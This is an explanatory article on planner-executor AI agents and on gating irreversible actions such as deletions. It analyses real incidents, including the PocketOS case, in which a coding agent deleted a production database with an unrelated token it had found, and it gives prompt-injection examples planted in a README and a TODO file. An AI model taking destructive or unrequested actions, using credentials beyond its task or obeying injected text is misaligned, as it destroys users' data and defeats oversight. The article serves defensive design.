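# Planner-executor agents and the gating of irreversible actions

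## Planners, executors and commands that cannot be undone

In a planner-executor agent, one software component works out the steps of a task and another carries them out. The planner is nearly always a language model, and the executor may be another model or ordinary code. People use these agents to repair programs, run servers and tidy files, and a mistaken command in any of these jobs can permanently destroy data. A gate checks a proposed action before it is executed, then allows it, refuses it, or holds it until somebody approves.

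An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell (the text interface through which an operating system takes commands), a file editor or a web service. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, notes that some authors call any prompt-and-response component an agent, while others insist on tools, planning or some control over the flow of execution. The model itself only produces text. When that text contains a tool call, the surrounding program, which holds the credentials and the code behind each tool, runs the call and usually feeds the result back to the model. Conventional software therefore always sits between the model's output and an action such as deleting a file, and a developer can add a check there. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating the model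 as an "untrusted code generator" and validating what it writes before anything runs.

### From thought to command

Many agents have no separate planner. They run a single loop called ReAct (reasoning and acting), introduced by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) in *ReAct*. If an agent can take actions from a set A, such as searching for a page, ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An item from L is a thought, which the program adds to the context, the running record the model receives before each step, without changing the environment. The program sends an item from A to the environment and adds the resulting observation to the context. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete.

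In the 2022 experiments, a bad action did little harm. For question answering, the model had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string in it, or finish with an answer. The other tests were a text game and a simulated web shop, where ReAct beat imitation and reinforcement learning methods by 34 percentage points in the game and 10 in the shop. Yao and colleagues read through a sample of failures on one question set and attributed 47% of them to faulty reasoning, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action, which wasted only a few Wikipedia queries.

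The model in those tests is long obsolete, so the 47% is no guide to current error rates. The loop is still in use, though. Weber finds that the coding agents of four major providers all run it, with some work handed to subagents. With a shell in place of Wikipedia, the sequence is the same. The model thinks, issues a command, reads the output and thinks again. The basic design does not distinguish a deletion from a search, so someone has to add any pause before a deletion.

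### Planner, executor, verifier

Splitting the agent into a planner and an executor produces a plan that can be inspected before the first command runs. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a version in which the planner takes the user's request and returns a structured plan. The plan may be a numbered list, a data file in which each entry names a step and the tool it needs, or a graph if some steps depend on others. The executor receives one step at a time and makes the tool calls. It can be a small, cheap model or a plain loop of code that maps steps to functions. It can also be a complete ReAct agent with a single step as its goal, in which case it again goes directly from thought to command within that step.

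An optional verifier inspects the plan before the executor starts. The verifier can be a person, another model, a set of rules, or a static analysis program, which examines code without running it. When the verifier is automated, Del Rosario and colleagues give it a different prompt, persona or model from the planner's so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. Auditors use a stricter version of this idea called separation of duties, in which no one party may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. For example, the bank clerk who enters a large payment does not release it. It is doubtful that two prompts to the same model count as two parties, because the model has the same training and probably the same blind spots under both.

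Designs also differ on whether the plan may change once work has begun. In the planner-executor architecture as Weber defines it, the workers report back and the planner revises the plan ("replanning") until the result is right. Under plan-then-execute, the planner fixes the whole plan before the agent reads any untrusted data, chiefly to defend against prompt injection.

Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that the agent reads as an instruction. In Dehghantanha's example, a user asks a coding assistant to set up a popular open-source project on his machine. The project's README, the introductory note that comes with the code, contains a line telling the AI to download and run a program from an attacker's site. That line is now in the model's context alongside the user's request, and the model can run shell commands.

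### What counts as irreversible

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect without prohibitive effort or expense. Deleting an untracked file is usually irreversible because Git, the version-control system most programmers use, keeps old copies only of files that someone has added to it. Dropping a database, which removes it and all its records, is irreversible if there is no backup. A force-push replaces a project's shared history with one person's version and can erase colleagues' work from it. Sending an email is also irreversible.

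Apart from the email, whether each of these can be undone depends on facts that aren't in the command. A colleague's laptop may still hold the overwritten history. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked the AI model Claude to update page numbers and found that it had deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus. He recovered them through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Without Dropbox, the deletion might well have been permanent.

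However, a backup that exists before a command runs may not survive it. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, let a coding agent operate Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure from a written description. Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder's production database, Indian-origin peer slams 'childish' prompt* reports that one command deleted his production database, which held two and a half years of student submissions, along with its automated snapshots. He recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud division. A gate that checked for a backup beforehand would have found one, and the command would then have deleted it. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan by hand and runs each destructive action himself.

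Whether an action can be undone depends as much on its target as on the backup. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that cleaned out a test copy of a developer's files, which should have been harmless. The copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point somewhere else on the disk, here to the developer's live files. The clean-up followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. It also destroyed the stored file contents that Git would have needed for a restore. Because recoverability depends on circumstances like these, some designs grade actions by how recoverable they are instead of dividing them into reversible and irreversible.

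### Clearing the build cache

A small invented case brings these pieces together. A build cache is a folder of intermediate files that a compiler keeps so that the next build goes faster. Losing it costs a few minutes. An agent is working on a project stored in the folder `/srv/shop`, and the disk is nearly full. The planner writes a step, the executor turns it into a shell command, and the shell fills in the variable and runs the result:

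```
Plan step:           Clear the build cache.
Command as written:  rm -rf "/srv/shop/$CACHE_DIR"
Command as run:      rm -rf "/srv/shop/"
```

`rm` removes files, `-r` includes everything inside a folder, and `-f` skips confirmation prompts. `$CACHE_DIR` is a placeholder that the shell replaces with a stored value. That value should have been `build/cache`, but nobody set it in this session. By default, a shell treats an unset variable as empty text and raises no error, so the command now targets the whole project, including source code, untracked files and the local Git history.

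A reviewer who reads the plan rightly approves it as routine housekeeping. The command is a recursive delete, which deserves a second look, but its path begins in the correct place and its variable has a reassuring name. The reviewer can't tell what the command will delete without also knowing the variable's value.

Other errors are visible in the command itself. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a command that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran and that deleted most of a user's Mac. It listed three project folders for removal, followed by `~/`, the shorthand for the user's entire home directory. A person who read the whole command before it ran could have stopped it.

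Real agents have made mistakes similar to the cache mistake. The closest is described in The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a blog's retelling of one user's bug report. On 19 July 2026 the head of a digitisation project at the Mythic Society, a heritage body in Bengaluru, was using Claude Code to clear an application cache. The agent's command searched for cache folders and passed each one to a second shell for deletion, but the first shell expanded the path variable while it was still empty. The command therefore ran a recursive delete from the root of the file system, and the society reportedly lost about 15% of its records. The blog's explanation of how the deletion reached so far is doubtful, because it relies on the command gaining privileges as it ran, which `rm` does not do. However, the quoting error that caused the early expansion is visible in the command that the blog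 prints.

*Incident 1433* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, records a user's report from November 2025 that Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted his whole D: drive when it set out to clear a project cache. A press report collected there attributes the deletion to a path-parsing error and adds that the command included a flag that suppresses Windows' confirmation prompt. The forum post *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request* describes a similar incident with another coding tool. These accounts come from users and are mostly unverified. For one variant, there is an account from the vendor. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 tried to redefine the home-directory variable as a temporary folder and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

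### Four places for a gate

Developers can place a gate at the plan, a structured action, the command string, or the operating system. Only a gate on the plan needs a planner, and the others also work with a single-loop agent. Weber likewise says that developers can add supervising agents to any architecture without altering it.

A person or a verifier can review the plan before any step runs. Del Rosario and colleagues consider this the most important moment for human review in high-stakes work, because models produce plans that are "convincingly wrong", and they argue that carefully supervising each step does not rescue a bad plan. This is a good reason to check for bad plans, but the cache plan is sound, so reviewing it more closely would not save the project folder.

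Approval in plain words has the same weakness. The Indian Express' *'I nearly had a heart attack'* reports that Nick Davidov, an investor, let the desktop agent Claude Cowork organise his wife's computer and granted its request to delete temporary Office files. The agent then deleted a folder with fifteen years of photographs. By his account, the deletion happened during an attempted rename, so his permission probably never covered the action that caused the loss. Apple keeps such files for 30 days, so he was able to start downloading them.

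With a **structured action**, the executor must name an operation from a fixed list and supply typed arguments, such as `clear_cache(project="shop")`, rather than write free-form shell commands. Ordinary code then works out the path, so the model has no variable to leave empty. If the operation is a more general `delete_directory(path)`, a few lines of code can refuse an empty path or one outside the cache.

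This form also suits the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the access its current job requires. Del Rosario and colleagues apply the principle at each step, so an executor adding up a total can use the calculator but cannot send email, even if the next step is to email the result. The drawback is that somebody must define every operation in advance, while much of a coding agent's usefulness comes from the shell's ability to do things that nobody listed.

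A check on the command string reads the text just before the shell receives it. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a deterministic check (fixed code that always gives the same verdict on the same command) on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands, with a false-positive rate of 10.0%. The checks on syntax and on whether the program exists caught half of all the errors and raised no false alarms. Every false alarm came from the check on flags, which relies on each tool's help text.

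But the target there is malformed commands, and `rm -rf "/srv/shop/$CACHE_DIR"` is well formed, so it would pass. A gate against this accident has to assess how dangerous a command is, as *CARE* (2026) attempts to do by scoring commands before they reach the shell, and it has to handle a variable whose value does not appear in the command's text. Anthropic has added a rule for this situation to Claude Code's auto mode, in which the tool decides which actions need the user's approval. It now asks before it runs `rm -rf` on a variable that it cannot resolve from context. The rule would hold the cache command for approval, along with some harmless commands whose variables have proper values that the tool cannot see.

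**The operating system.** A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system, on what a process can read, write or reach, however the command is worded. In a common arrangement, which Del Rosario and colleagues recommend, the program starts a fresh container (an isolated environment with its own file system), copies the agent's code in, runs it, collects the output and destroys the container. A mistaken delete inside the container removes files that were about to be destroyed anyway. According to Sottiaux, the home-directory deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access and switched the sandbox off.

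How well a sandbox protects files depends on where it lets the agent write. An agent that builds the shop project needs to write in `/srv/shop`, and a sandbox that grants this will let the cache command delete the whole project. Granting write access only to `build/cache`, and only for that step, would prevent this. At the Mythic Society the agent was working inside a virtual machine, but the user's Windows drives were attached to it, and according to The CyberSec Guru the deletion reached them. Containers also add delay and expense, and Del Rosario and colleagues accept that low-risk steps such as reading a report may run with lighter isolation.

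A sandbox on the developer's machine does not protect a cloud database if the agent has network access and a credential for the provider's service. The deletion then happens on the provider's servers, in response to a valid request.

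## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and customer records for car-rental firms. The agent sent one valid request to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, and the deletion took about nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day, and Railway published its own a few days later.

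### From a credential error to a deleted volume

Crane gives the fullest sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, built into the code editor Cursor, was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service where developers test changes away from the live (production) version, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the disk storage attached to a database.

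To delete a volume the agent needed an API token, a string that serves as a password when one program sends commands to another company's service. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says he had no idea that it could also delete storage. The agent used `curl`, a general-purpose program for sending web requests, to send Railway this instruction:

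```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Railway's server accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume, which held production data. Railway keeps a volume's backups inside the volume, so those were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

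### What Railway recovered, and where accounts differ

On Sunday Crane wrote that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had recovered the data within 30 minutes of hearing about the problem, and Cooper confirmed this to ABC News (Leib, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026). Railway also says the customer has all its data again (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). One unsigned article, Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds*, puts the final loss at 46 minutes of data, but neither company has confirmed this. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports "significant data loss", which fits Crane's first post better than the outcome.

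Crane and Railway disagree about the backups, but both accounts can be true. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups, and that the agent's request made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane therefore had no recent copy he could reach, while Railway's staff did. Although the deletion was reversible, he had good reason to think otherwise for most of a weekend.

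Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about whether Railway tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that every token has full authority. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice of scope obvious.

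Secondary accounts differ on what the agent was supposed to be doing. Java Companion, in *How Claude Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds*, describes a request to migrate a database, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to production. Crane and Abdelwahab are more reliable sources. Crane describes a staging task and a token that the agent found on its own, and Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database.

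It is less clear whether Cursor was in Plan Mode, which is meant to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Clauday says it was. So does document8n, a Railway customer relaying what he had seen on X, in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*. If they are right, PocketOS already had a gate and it failed. In the long post, Crane criticises Plan Mode over earlier incidents but does not say that it was active that Friday. Cursor is known to have switched from planning to acting by itself, though nobody has tied this fault to PocketOS. Its staff acknowledge several reports of the fault in the forum thread *I can't believe this bug is back again*, including one in which the editor switched after a message that the switch had been rejected.

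### The "confession" and the written rules

Crane then asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane called this a confession, and much of the press coverage did too.

The agent's explanation is generated text, not evidence of why it acted. When a user asks a model to explain itself, the model receives the conversation so far, here including the rules, the command and a question from an angry customer, and writes a plausible continuation, which may happen to be right. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to treat details from the chatbot with skepticism. Some of the reply can be checked elsewhere. The command exists, and Crane says the rules match Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's settings, but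 the claim about guessing has no such support.

The agent deleted the database even though the model's context included instructions against destructive actions. One instruction, as the agent quoted it, barred destructive Git commands such as a force-push unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule does not cover a request to a cloud provider. A developer could write a broader rule, but applying it would still be left to the model alone. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in the provider's API and its tokens.

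The incident shows that a rule in a prompt is not a gate, because nothing stops the command if the model disregards the rule. Measuring how often written rules fail would require a test over many cases. In *Agent Ran Database Command in Ask Mode*, a Cursor staff member describes the same weakness of prompt rules in the product's read-only Ask mode, explaining that enforcement through the prompt does not always work with other companies' models and that the team is working on stricter enforcement in the tools themselves.

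### Where a gate could have stopped the deletion

Nobody has rerun the incident with a gate in place, so the following analysis is based on the command and on Railway's description of its service.

A person reviewing the plan beforehand would probably have seen a harmless staging task, because the agent improvised the deletion after the credential error. Plan review helps only if any step the executor adds later either fails or goes back for approval. Even then, the revised step might have read "delete the staging volume and create a new one", which a busy reviewer could reasonably have approved. The agent had misidentified the volume, and the plan would have relied on the agent's description of it.

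Structured actions would have been safer, because an agent limited to operations such as `update_credential(environment="staging")` cannot delete a volume. Railway's own agent works in a similar way, using a fixed set of tools and staging destructive changes until the user reviews them. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, a customer posting as danniel-porto thought that this agent had erased his production volume. An automated reply pointed out that his screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded", so it had never taken effect.

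But a list of safe tools gives no protection if the agent also has a shell and can find a token. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent using Railway's MCP server (a connection that exposes a set of predefined tools) cannot "go rogue" is too strong. It holds only if the agent has no other route to Railway, and PocketOS's agent had one through `curl`.

The effectiveness of a check on the command itself depends largely on how it interprets the text. `curl` is an everyday program, and the destructive part of the request is in the data it sends. In the Ask mode thread, Cursor's staff suggest requiring approval for commands that contain terms such as `psql`, `rm`, `DROP` and `UPDATE`. None of these terms appears in the visible text of the PocketOS request. A check designed for Railway's operations would easily recognise `volumeDelete`.

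To judge how bad the deletion would be, the check would also need to know the volume's purpose. The ID is a string of letters and digits that doesn't show whether the volume is used in production. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes a volume instance as a volume in one environment, whereas the delete operation removes the volume and all its data. One ID can therefore plausibly cover both staging and production. The agent's reply suggests that this happened, though Abdelwahab simply calls the target a production volume. In either case, a gate with read access to Railway could have looked up where the volume was in use before allowing the request. As with Grigorev's snapshots, finding a backup would have given little assurance that the data could be recovered, because deleting the volume also deleted its backups.

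A simpler gate would hold every volume deletion for a person to approve, with no lookup. How well that works depends on how often people delete volumes and what the approval request tells them. About a year before the incident, tlonny wrote on Railway's forum, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, that he often wiped test volumes and feared wiping production by accident. Someone in his position might approve the wrong deletion if the request showed only an ID. Cursor can also ask before running a command. In *Agent deletes critical files without confirmation*, staff replying to IAmX (2025) list its settings as Ask, Allowlist and Everything. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says which setting PocketOS used.

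An operating-system sandbox could have blocked connections to Railway or kept the agent from reading files outside its task. Restricting reads would have hidden the token only if it was in a folder the agent had no need to open, and Crane does not say where it was. Limits on writing files would not have protected the database, because it was in the cloud.

Crane would put the gate at Railway, where it would cover every caller. He wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or responding to a text message or email. Typing the name is a weak check, since an agent that can write the request can also type a name. A message to a phone that the agent can't read is a real barrier, but it would also halt automated deployment scripts, which rely on Railway acting as soon as a valid request arrives.

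### Limiting the damage without a gate

A narrower token might have stopped the deletion without any check on the agent's judgement. PocketOS wanted to manage domains, and a token that could only change domains would have been safe. However, Abdelwahab describes Railway's ordinary tokens as differing in how much of an account they reach, and he mentions detailed permissions only for outside applications that act for a user. If PocketOS wanted to manage production domains, a token limited to the production environment would have suited the job but might still have been able to delete the production volume.

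Delayed deletion is more forgiving because nobody has to recognise the danger in advance. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could undo a deletion. The older API operation that the agent called had no such delay, and Railway added one after the incident. With a delay in place, Crane could have reversed the deletion himself that afternoon, since he noticed the loss and alerted Railway within ten minutes. A delay also leaves scripts working as before and never blocks a harmless request. However, someone must notice the deletion in time, and the service may still be down until they do.

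The 48-hour delay covers little beyond the deletion of a volume. It does not apply to a volume that has been wiped rather than deleted, according to a reply to muckenhammer-create in the Railway forum thread *Production Data Loss*. It also does not cover commands run inside the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had destroyed an active business's tables and asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply was that the volume was intact, the database had run a valid command, and Railway could not reverse it without backups that the customer had set up. The customer fairly complained that the PocketOS statement had implied wider protection.

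Separate backups protect against both kinds of loss, as long as the credential that can delete the data cannot also delete the backups. Railway still warns in its guide to database backups that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and recommends that customers also make their own logical dumps, or exports of the database's contents. Restoring from a dump loses any changes made since it was taken, up to a day's bookings if dumps are daily. The practice of keeping separate backups is older than coding agents. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of a $124 billion Australian fund, and replication between regions did not prevent the loss. The fund kept its data because it had a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024).

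Recovery still has limits that a gate does not. Although Railway had a usable copy all along, PocketOS's customers spent Saturday without their bookings.

### The wrong database in July 2026

A later case involved a similar mix-up, but the command was less obviously destructive. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a developer's report that on 28 July Claude Opus 5 reset the live database of a personal project while repairing its schema, the definition of its tables. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a schema. The comparison uses a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma may empty. The agent supplied the production database's address instead, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

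This developer had given the agent access to production, so a stray token was not the cause. The PocketOS request contained the word "Delete", but a command that compares two things looks safe, and a gate that searched for destructive words would probably have let it through. A deterministic check could have blocked the command by refusing any known production address in the shadow-database setting. Holding deleted volumes for 48 hours would not have helped, because the tables were lost from a database that was still running.

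Prisma's maker argues for changing the tool. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) calls such losses failures of tools rather than of agents, and Prisma says its version 8 has no reset command and no shadow database. Madden is promoting his company's product, but the change would prevent this particular accident for people as well as agents. The agent would still have the production password and could use it with any other database tool.

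## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted data

The PocketOS agent encountered an error and responded with a deletion nobody had asked for. Text hidden in a file can similarly lead an agent to add a deletion. Plan-then-execute is meant to prevent added steps, whatever prompts them, by fixing the plan before the agent opens any file, page or message.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, present fixing the plan in advance as one of six designs that restrict an agent to make it more resistant to prompt injection. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They don't rely on the model to recognise an attack, because they think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to be able to offer reliable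 guarantees.

### A plan written from the request alone

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise `TODO.md`, a file in the `/srv/shop` project, and save the summary. Somebody has added a line to the file telling AI assistants to delete `/srv/shop/src`, the directory with the source code. The planner receives the request and a list of tools, and writes three steps:

```
Step  Action                                         Tool available
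1     notes = read_file("/srv/shop/TODO.md")         read_file
2     summary = summarise(notes)                     none
3     write_file("/srv/shop/summary.txt", summary)   write_file
```

After any reviewer has approved the plan, the executor opens the file, and the hidden line enters the agent's data for the first time. In a ReAct loop, the model would read the line and then choose its next action, which could be a deletion. Here the planner has already chosen the next action. The line may well mislead the model that reads it in step 2, but the model has no tools in that step. The worst it can do is write a bad summary, which step 3 saves under the name fixed in the plan.

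In computer security, control-flow integrity means that a program can follow only the paths its policy permits. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts this definition to agents. The planner writes the plan as a program, P, from the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. P then computes the next tool call from the tool results so far. An attacker who controls a file controls some of those results but cannot change P. If P contains no call to a delete tool, the file's contents cannot add one.

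The results can still determine which branch of P the executor takes. If the plan includes "if the disk is nearly full, delete the old logs", a false disk reading can set off the deletion.

The argument also depends on narrow tools. If the tool in step 2 were a shell, the model could write a delete command within that step, without needing another step in the plan. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore have the planner name one tool for each step, and their executor creates a temporary agent with only that tool. In CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, a developer can get a similar effect by listing the tools for each task, which overrides the agent's own list. If the developer forgets to do this, the agent keeps all its tools, and no error message shows that the protection is missing. Finally, the argument assumes that the executor follows the plan, which is less certain when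 the executor is itself a model.

### Arguments that the plan leaves open

Now suppose the user asks the agent to delete the old export directory that `TODO.md` mentions. The plan has to include a deletion, and the planner doesn't know the path yet:

```
Step  Action                                         Tool available
1     notes = read_file("/srv/shop/TODO.md")         read_file
2     path = extract_path(notes)                     none
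3     delete_directory(path)                         delete_directory
```

The file used to list `/srv/shop/old-exports`, but somebody has changed the entry to `/srv/shop/src`. The executor runs the three approved steps in order and deletes the source code. An out-of-date note would do the same damage without an attacker.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their example, an assistant must email today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan fixes the boss's address, so no calendar entry can redirect the email, but the body comes from the calendar, so an injected entry can change it. A planner should therefore write the arguments of destructive actions into the plan whenever the request supplies them, so that, for example, the contents of a file cannot change a path the user typed.

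*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* examines ten applications and recommends plan-then-execute as an option for only three, with reservations about each. In an assistant that finds and sorts files, commands that look harmless, such as `find` and `mv`, can be unsafe in combination. By default, `mv` also overwrites an existing file of the same name, so a plan with no delete command can still destroy data. In an email and calendar assistant, untrusted text can influence the recipients and wording of messages that the plan allows. In an agent that answers questions from a database, the model does not see the query results under this design, so it cannot judge whether they answer the question.

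"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" does not propose plan-then-execute for its tenth application, a coding agent. In the safest design it offers, a separate model without tools converts outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted description of the available functions, for instance with names of no more than 30 characters. The coding agent sees only this description, so it has to program without the original explanations or sample code, which is a serious limitation.

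Open arguments also weaken human review of the plan. A reviewer who reads `delete_directory(path)` has to approve it without knowing the path. Del Rosario and colleagues cite user studies in which people who took part in planning did not consistently improve the plans and sometimes introduced errors. People did better when they were shown a specific action. For many critical systems, Del Rosario and colleagues therefore recommend automatic planning with a person supervising execution, plus expert review of the plan for the highest risks. Pausing just before a deletion runs also lets the reviewer see the actual path, and someone who accepted `path` in the plan would probably not approve deleting `/srv/shop/src`.

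### Checking where a value came from

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, a 2025 design, handles open arguments by recording the origin of every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the design. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. A second, quarantined model has no tools and processes untrusted text, for example by extracting a path from a file. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable whose contents the privileged model never reads.

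The interpreter also labels each value with the sources it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short function called a policy checks the arguments and their labels, then either allows the call or denies it with a reason. One policy that Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source. A developer could write the same rule for `delete_directory`. In the export example, `path` would be labeled as coming from `TODO.md`, so the interpreter would refuse the deletion.

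It would also refuse if nobody had tampered with the file, because the correct path, `/srv/shop/old-exports`, has the same origin as the false one, and the label records only the origin. The developer can accept this mistaken refusal or have the program show the path to a person.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends using these checks alongside a sandbox, because a sandbox applies the same permissions to a process regardless of where its data came from. It also criticises the choice of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make plans harder to analyse, and suggests a purpose-built language instead.

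Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how well CaMeL resists injected instructions in systems where one agent hands work to others. They extended AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, to several agents and ran it with five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran it separately. The remaining successes violate the guarantee CaMeL is supposed to provide. CaMeL's design relies on an agent's instructions coming from a trusted user, but in these systems they may come from another agent. A modified version that passes the labels along when one agent calls another reduced the rate to 0.0%, with a modest loss of usefulness for the strongest models.

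These tests of CaMeL used no policies on arguments, so they show that CaMeL keeps out injected steps, but not how often it would stop an approved deletion from hitting the wrong target.

The policies can stop an agent from completing harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own extension on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as the planner. CaMeL completed 49 of them. Another 22 failed under both systems because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and both systems blocked 17. A stronger planner would probably fix many of the failed plans. It would help less with the blocked tasks, where the plan broke a security rule even though the request was harmless.

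### Checking the whole plan at once

CaMeL checks tool calls one at a time as the plan runs, so if it blocks the eighth call, the first seven have already happened. A half-finished job can itself be a problem, for instance when an agent has moved files out of a directory and cannot move the replacements in.

CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the entire plan before the first tool call. It translates the program into a finite set of states with every possible path between them, and a model checker, a program that searches such paths exhaustively, looks for one that breaks a rule. In their notation, a rule for deletions could read:

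```
AG( call_delete_directory ⇒ approval_requested )
```

AG means "in every state on every path", so the checker rejects the plan if any path reaches a deletion before a request for approval. The paper's example applies a rule of this form to a security team's agent that can disconnect a computer from the network. The rule only requires the plan to include a request for approval before the action, so the approval tool itself must halt the plan if approval is denied.

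When a plan fails the check, the checker returns the path that broke the rule, and the planner uses it to write a better plan. This replanning doesn't weaken the defence against injection, because no tool has run and the planner hasn't read any untrusted data.

CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans in a test, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the comparison mainly confirms that the checker works. CaMeLoT could also reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo, which is a fairer measure of the range of policies it can handle. Most of the other six depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file. The value of `$CACHE_DIR` in the build-cache accident also exists only at run time.

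In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) question whether the planner's other input, the descriptions of available tools, is safe. A planner normally needs these descriptions, but in an app store they come from strangers. Li and colleagues found that a malicious app's description could make the planner in an earlier system leave out a competing app. Their design, Abstract-Concrete-Execute, therefore hides the installed apps from the planner.

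The planner first writes an abstract plan using invented apps, such as a document loader and a text summariser. Each has a name, a description, and input and output types. A second stage matches each invented app to an installed one. A model judges every pair separately, so the description of one app cannot affect the choice of another. Fixed code then checks where the data would flow, and the executor runs each app in its own container with only the permissions it needs.

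The flow check gives each piece of data a secrecy label and each app a clearance. Li and colleagues write a ⊑ b when data labelled a may flow to a place labelled b, and a ⊔ b for the label of data that combines both. An app with clearance f may receive inputs labelled x₁ to xₙ only if

x₁ ⊔ x₂ ⊔ … ⊔ xₙ ⊑ f

If a plan loads bank details and passes them to an email app cleared only for personal data, ACE rejects the match between the plan and the app before anything runs. However, the check uses secrecy labels to catch leaks, so it wouldn't stop a plan from deleting the wrong directory, which reveals no data.

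Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 cases in which the output of one app contains instructions to call another, harmful app. ACE never called the harmful app. This result does not depend on the model, because ACE never puts an app's output into a model's prompt. But the test counted only whether a harmful app ran, so it would not have detected a corrupted argument passed to a harmless app. ACE handled 75.2% of the users' requests correctly with its best pair of models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and 47.2% with GPT-4o in both roles. Most of the best pair's failures came from not matching the right app. Newer models would probably do better.

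A whole-plan check can also be very simple. Sinha (2026), in *AnovaX*, describes a desktop voice assistant of about 1,800 lines of Python, in which Google's Gemini turns a spoken request into a list of steps. A single function examines the list:

- Every step must use one of eleven permitted tools, which include opening an app, typing text and taking a screenshot.
- The user's words and the text in every step must match none of about thirty forbidden patterns, such as `rm -rf`, `sudo` and "password".
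- The plan may have no more than eight steps, with similar limits on waiting times and on plans within plans.

If any step fails a check, AnovaX rejects the whole plan before running any of it. In Sinha's tests, which he checked by hand with five tries for each kind of request, it refused "delete my downloads folder". Sinha acknowledges that most of the protection comes from the list of permitted tools, which includes no delete tool or shell tool. The forbidden patterns are cruder and would presumably also block a request to search the web for advice on choosing a password.

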